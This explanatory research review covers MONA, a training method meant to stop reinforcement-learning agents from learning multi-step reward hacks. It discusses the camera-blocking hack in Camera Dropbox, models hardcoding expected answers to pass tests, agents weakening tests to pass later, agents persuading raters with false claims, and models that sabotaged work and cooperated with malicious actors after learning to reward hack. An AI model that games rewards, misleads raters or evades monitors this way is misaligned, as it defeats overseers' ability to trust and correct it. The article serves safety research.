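Approval can guide an agent that looks only one step ahead. Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval from a policy that performs the task as intended, then added different amounts of random noise. With accurate approval, the one-step agent did the task without hacking, but hacking returned at longer horizons. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without hacking at some intermediate horizon.

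The small differences in value between neighboring positions help explain this. A step toward the goal is worth only 0.02 more than a step away from it. If each forecast has an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the agent picks the better of the two moves only 56 percent of the time. Looking further ahead brings the actual reward of 1 into the comparison.

The safe horizon also depends on how many steps the hack takes. When blocking the camera required more boxes, the agent could look further ahead before it started hacking. A developer who doesn't know about a hack can't know how many steps it takes, and so has to guess the horizon conservatively.

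The researchers repeated the experiment with a neural network trained by PPO. In one version, they started from a policy that always hacked, and MONA trained it to do the intended task instead. This is evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces, since failure to discover the hack can't explain why a policy that already hacked stopped doing so.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the PPO results using the original team's released data, then replaced the exact approval with learned approval. One classifier predicted the probability that an action would lead to the intended behavior, and another predicted the probability that it would lead to hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

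| Training | Hacked | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO, released data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval, released data | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best new run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm the published comparison, but they don't come from a new run of the experiment. The third row is hard to interpret because Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. Its average true return was −0.363. An agent that wanders for the full 50 steps without scoring gets −0.5, so this one probably ran out of time in most episodes. If it rarely pushed one box into the hole, it had little chance to push in two.

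Heath makes the same point and notes that most of the new results come from a single seed. Longer training could produce a capable agent that still doesn't hack, or one that learns to exploit the classifiers.

### Approval computed from outcomes

MONA requires the overseer to judge an action without observing its consequences. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

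| Source of approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how he would finish the task himself | Rejects plans he couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Misses good plans he doesn't understand |
| A prediction market or research team makes the forecast | May predict a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
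| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in reality | The agent can nudge him into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | Is equivalent to ordinary training |

The test-writing experiment used approval of the second kind. To test a kind further down the list, the researchers returned to the loan task. After the agent's first step, a model with frozen weights completed the task, and the researchers used its final score as the approval for that step. Multi-step hacking returned, even though the agent still optimized only one step at a time.

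The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later behavior, but it could learn which first steps raised the frozen model's score. Some of these steps set up the hack, and the approval rewarded them along with honest improvements because both raised the score.

A second theorem in the same paper similarly shows that if the approval equals the expected later reward under the best possible policy, MONA also finds that policy. This is desirable if the reward is correct, but if it has a loophole, the best policy uses it, and MONA's short horizon does not prevent this.

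Human forecasts can also bring outcomes back into the reward in a less obvious way, when the overseer foresees a success but not how the agent will achieve it. Filan put to Lindner an argument by the researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI writes the first paragraph of a book and the overseer imagines the rest. If the overseer imagines a bestseller without realizing that it is propaganda, he approves the paragraph. He would give it no special approval if he foresaw neither the sales nor the propaganda, and he would object if he foresaw both.

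Lindner accepted that this could happen but thought it unlikely for a person working through the consequences. He agreed that a prediction market could fail in this way, since traders are paid to predict the score. Filan suggested another case, in which an agent sets up a company to pursue a goal. The overseer may correctly expect the company to make money but be unable to foresee its methods. Lindner said the team has no general solution to this problem.

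### Foresight or hindsight

MONA evaluates an action before its outcome is seen, whereas hindsight feedback evaluates it afterward. Farquhar and colleagues say that Liang and colleagues' hindsight method addresses sycophancy, a single-step hack, but that hindsight can encourage multi-step hacks. For future superhuman systems, they recommend using foresight and addressing single-step hacks with other methods.

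Supporters of hindsight can reply that a persuasive agent can distort a forecast. If the approval comes from the customer who believed the false claim about the television, MONA will reinforce the lie.

They can also question how much the frozen-model experiment shows about hindsight feedback. The approval in that experiment was a raw score, and nobody judged how the model had earned it. In the shopping study, the outcome depended on product features that the chatbot couldn't change. Lindner partly supports this reply in his interview with Filan. He would be more suspicious if a simulation showed a person taking a mind-altering chemical and then approving of it than if he had already taken it.

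Supporters of MONA can answer that this helps only if the hack is visible in the simulation. A loan decision can look ordinary even if the reason for it was improper. Their objection applies more strongly to CollabLLM than to the shopping study, because in CollabLLM the model itself continues the conversation.

A two-step version of the shopping task could test these claims. In the first step, the chatbot writes a checklist for deciding whether a purchase is suitable. In the second, it recommends a product. A false claim about the product is a single-step hack. Leaving an important feature off the checklist and then recommending a product without that feature is a multi-step hack. With one-step credit, the two sides' arguments predict the following:

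| How the rater judges each step | False claims | Incomplete checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the purchase | Rewarded if the rater believes them | Rewarded only if they look better than complete ones |
| Simulated purchase, checked with the chatbot's list | Rewarded if the list omits the feature | Rewarded |
| Simulated purchase, checked with a fixed list | Penalized | Not rewarded |

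Repeating all three with full credit for later rewards would separate the effect of the horizon from that of the rating. If the fixed list prevented both hacks, hindsight would be the better choice wherever an independent record of the outcome exists. If agents still produced good-looking simulated purchases that customers didn't want, the case for foresight would be stronger.

### Remaining hacks and lost strategies

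MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the test-writing task, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognized each test input and returned the expected answer. This happened more often under ordinary training, and the researchers controlled it with the penalty for long programs. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are easier to find because they have to fit within one step. They advise making each step no larger than developers can evaluate accurately, which could severely restrict an agent that writes thousands of lines at a time.

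The method also gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The paper's example is move 37 by the program AlphaGo in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took the move for a blunder but later considered it brilliant. An overseer who shared their first impression would have discouraged it.

Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks this example is less damaging than it seems. Lee thought hard about the move, and commentators found it unusual but not foolish. People can often recognize a good idea they wouldn't have had themselves, so MONA could still produce an agent better than its overseer.

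Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this claim. In their proof, the approval is the reward an expert would expect to earn by taking over after the agent's action. If the expert's usual move leads to a total of 5, but an unusual move followed by the expert's normal play leads to 7, MONA selects the unusual move. The agent therefore earns at least as much as the expert from every starting point, while perfect imitation would only match the expert. The proof assumes perfect optimization and accurate values, and its result is about the measured reward.

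How much better the agent could become is an open question. Filan proposed training a Go program using a strong amateur's evaluation of each position as the approval signal, then measuring how far the program surpasses the amateur. Lindner liked the idea. Go has a clear winner, so the experiment would measure how much performance is lost by using MONA, without dispute about what counts as good play.

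In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time. They thought developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking before it caused catastrophic harm, and advised them to improve monitoring first. They made an exception where a monitor might miss disguised failures and even rare ones would be unacceptable. Ordinary training against a weak monitor can teach an agent to evade it.

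### Planning that training did not reward

Removing the incentive for multi-step hacks doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid them. Training on single steps can still produce behavior organized over many steps. For example, a language model trained only to predict the next token can write a coherent paragraph. A model might also carry over a habit of planning from earlier training and use it to pursue a goal that its rewards never reinforced.

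An agent can also find a hack by accident. If the first step earns high approval for an unrelated reason, training reinforces it, and the agent may then discover that the second step earns reward immediately. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than deliberately searching for hacks, but because of it they cannot prove that a shorter horizon always leads to less hacking. Looking further ahead can even lower the reward. In one of their three-step examples, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

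There is mixed evidence on whether learned reward hacking spreads to behavior that nobody rewarded. According to the forum post *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that it did. Their models had received extra training on synthetic documents and then learned to hack rewards in real coding environments. The models then sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious actors. Preventing the reward hacking was one of three remedies that worked. This suggests that MONA could have wider benefits if it prevents the first hack, though it wouldn't remove bad habits that a model already had.

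### Longer-running agents

The language model experiments had only two steps, and Heath's used a small grid. Neither is much like training a coding agent that takes hundreds of steps.

Training methods for such agents have largely moved in the opposite direction. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) describes a growing use of rewards from a program that checks only the final state, such as the contents of a database. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a form of GRPO for such tasks. Under this method, an agent that weakens a test on turn 3 and passes it on turn 40 gets credit for both turns.

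Giving each turn its own reward doesn't necessarily solve this. *TRACE* (2026) credits a tool call with increases in the likelihood of the correct answer over the next several steps, and combines that credit with the final reward. This helps identify useful searches, but the credit depends on what happens after the call, which MONA does not allow. The test-writing experiment also showed that a model can learn a multi-step hack under ordinary training even when every step has its own reward.

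Tests of coding agents suggest that the problem grows with the length of a run. In *SpecBench* (2026), the gap between success on the proxy task and success on the real task grew from 26.4 percent at step 10 to 57.8 percent at step 100. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex hacked in 70.5 percent of runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 84.0 percent. These tests gave finished models more steps to work with, so they don't show how the models would behave after training with a shorter optimization horizon. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), which proposes a different remedy, lists training over several turns as future work.

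Applying MONA to such agents would require many forecasts. A batch of 400 runs with 100 steps each has 40,000 steps to judge, which would take about 667 hours at one minute per step. A model would have to make most of these judgments, and the agent could then learn to exploit that model's errors one step at a time.
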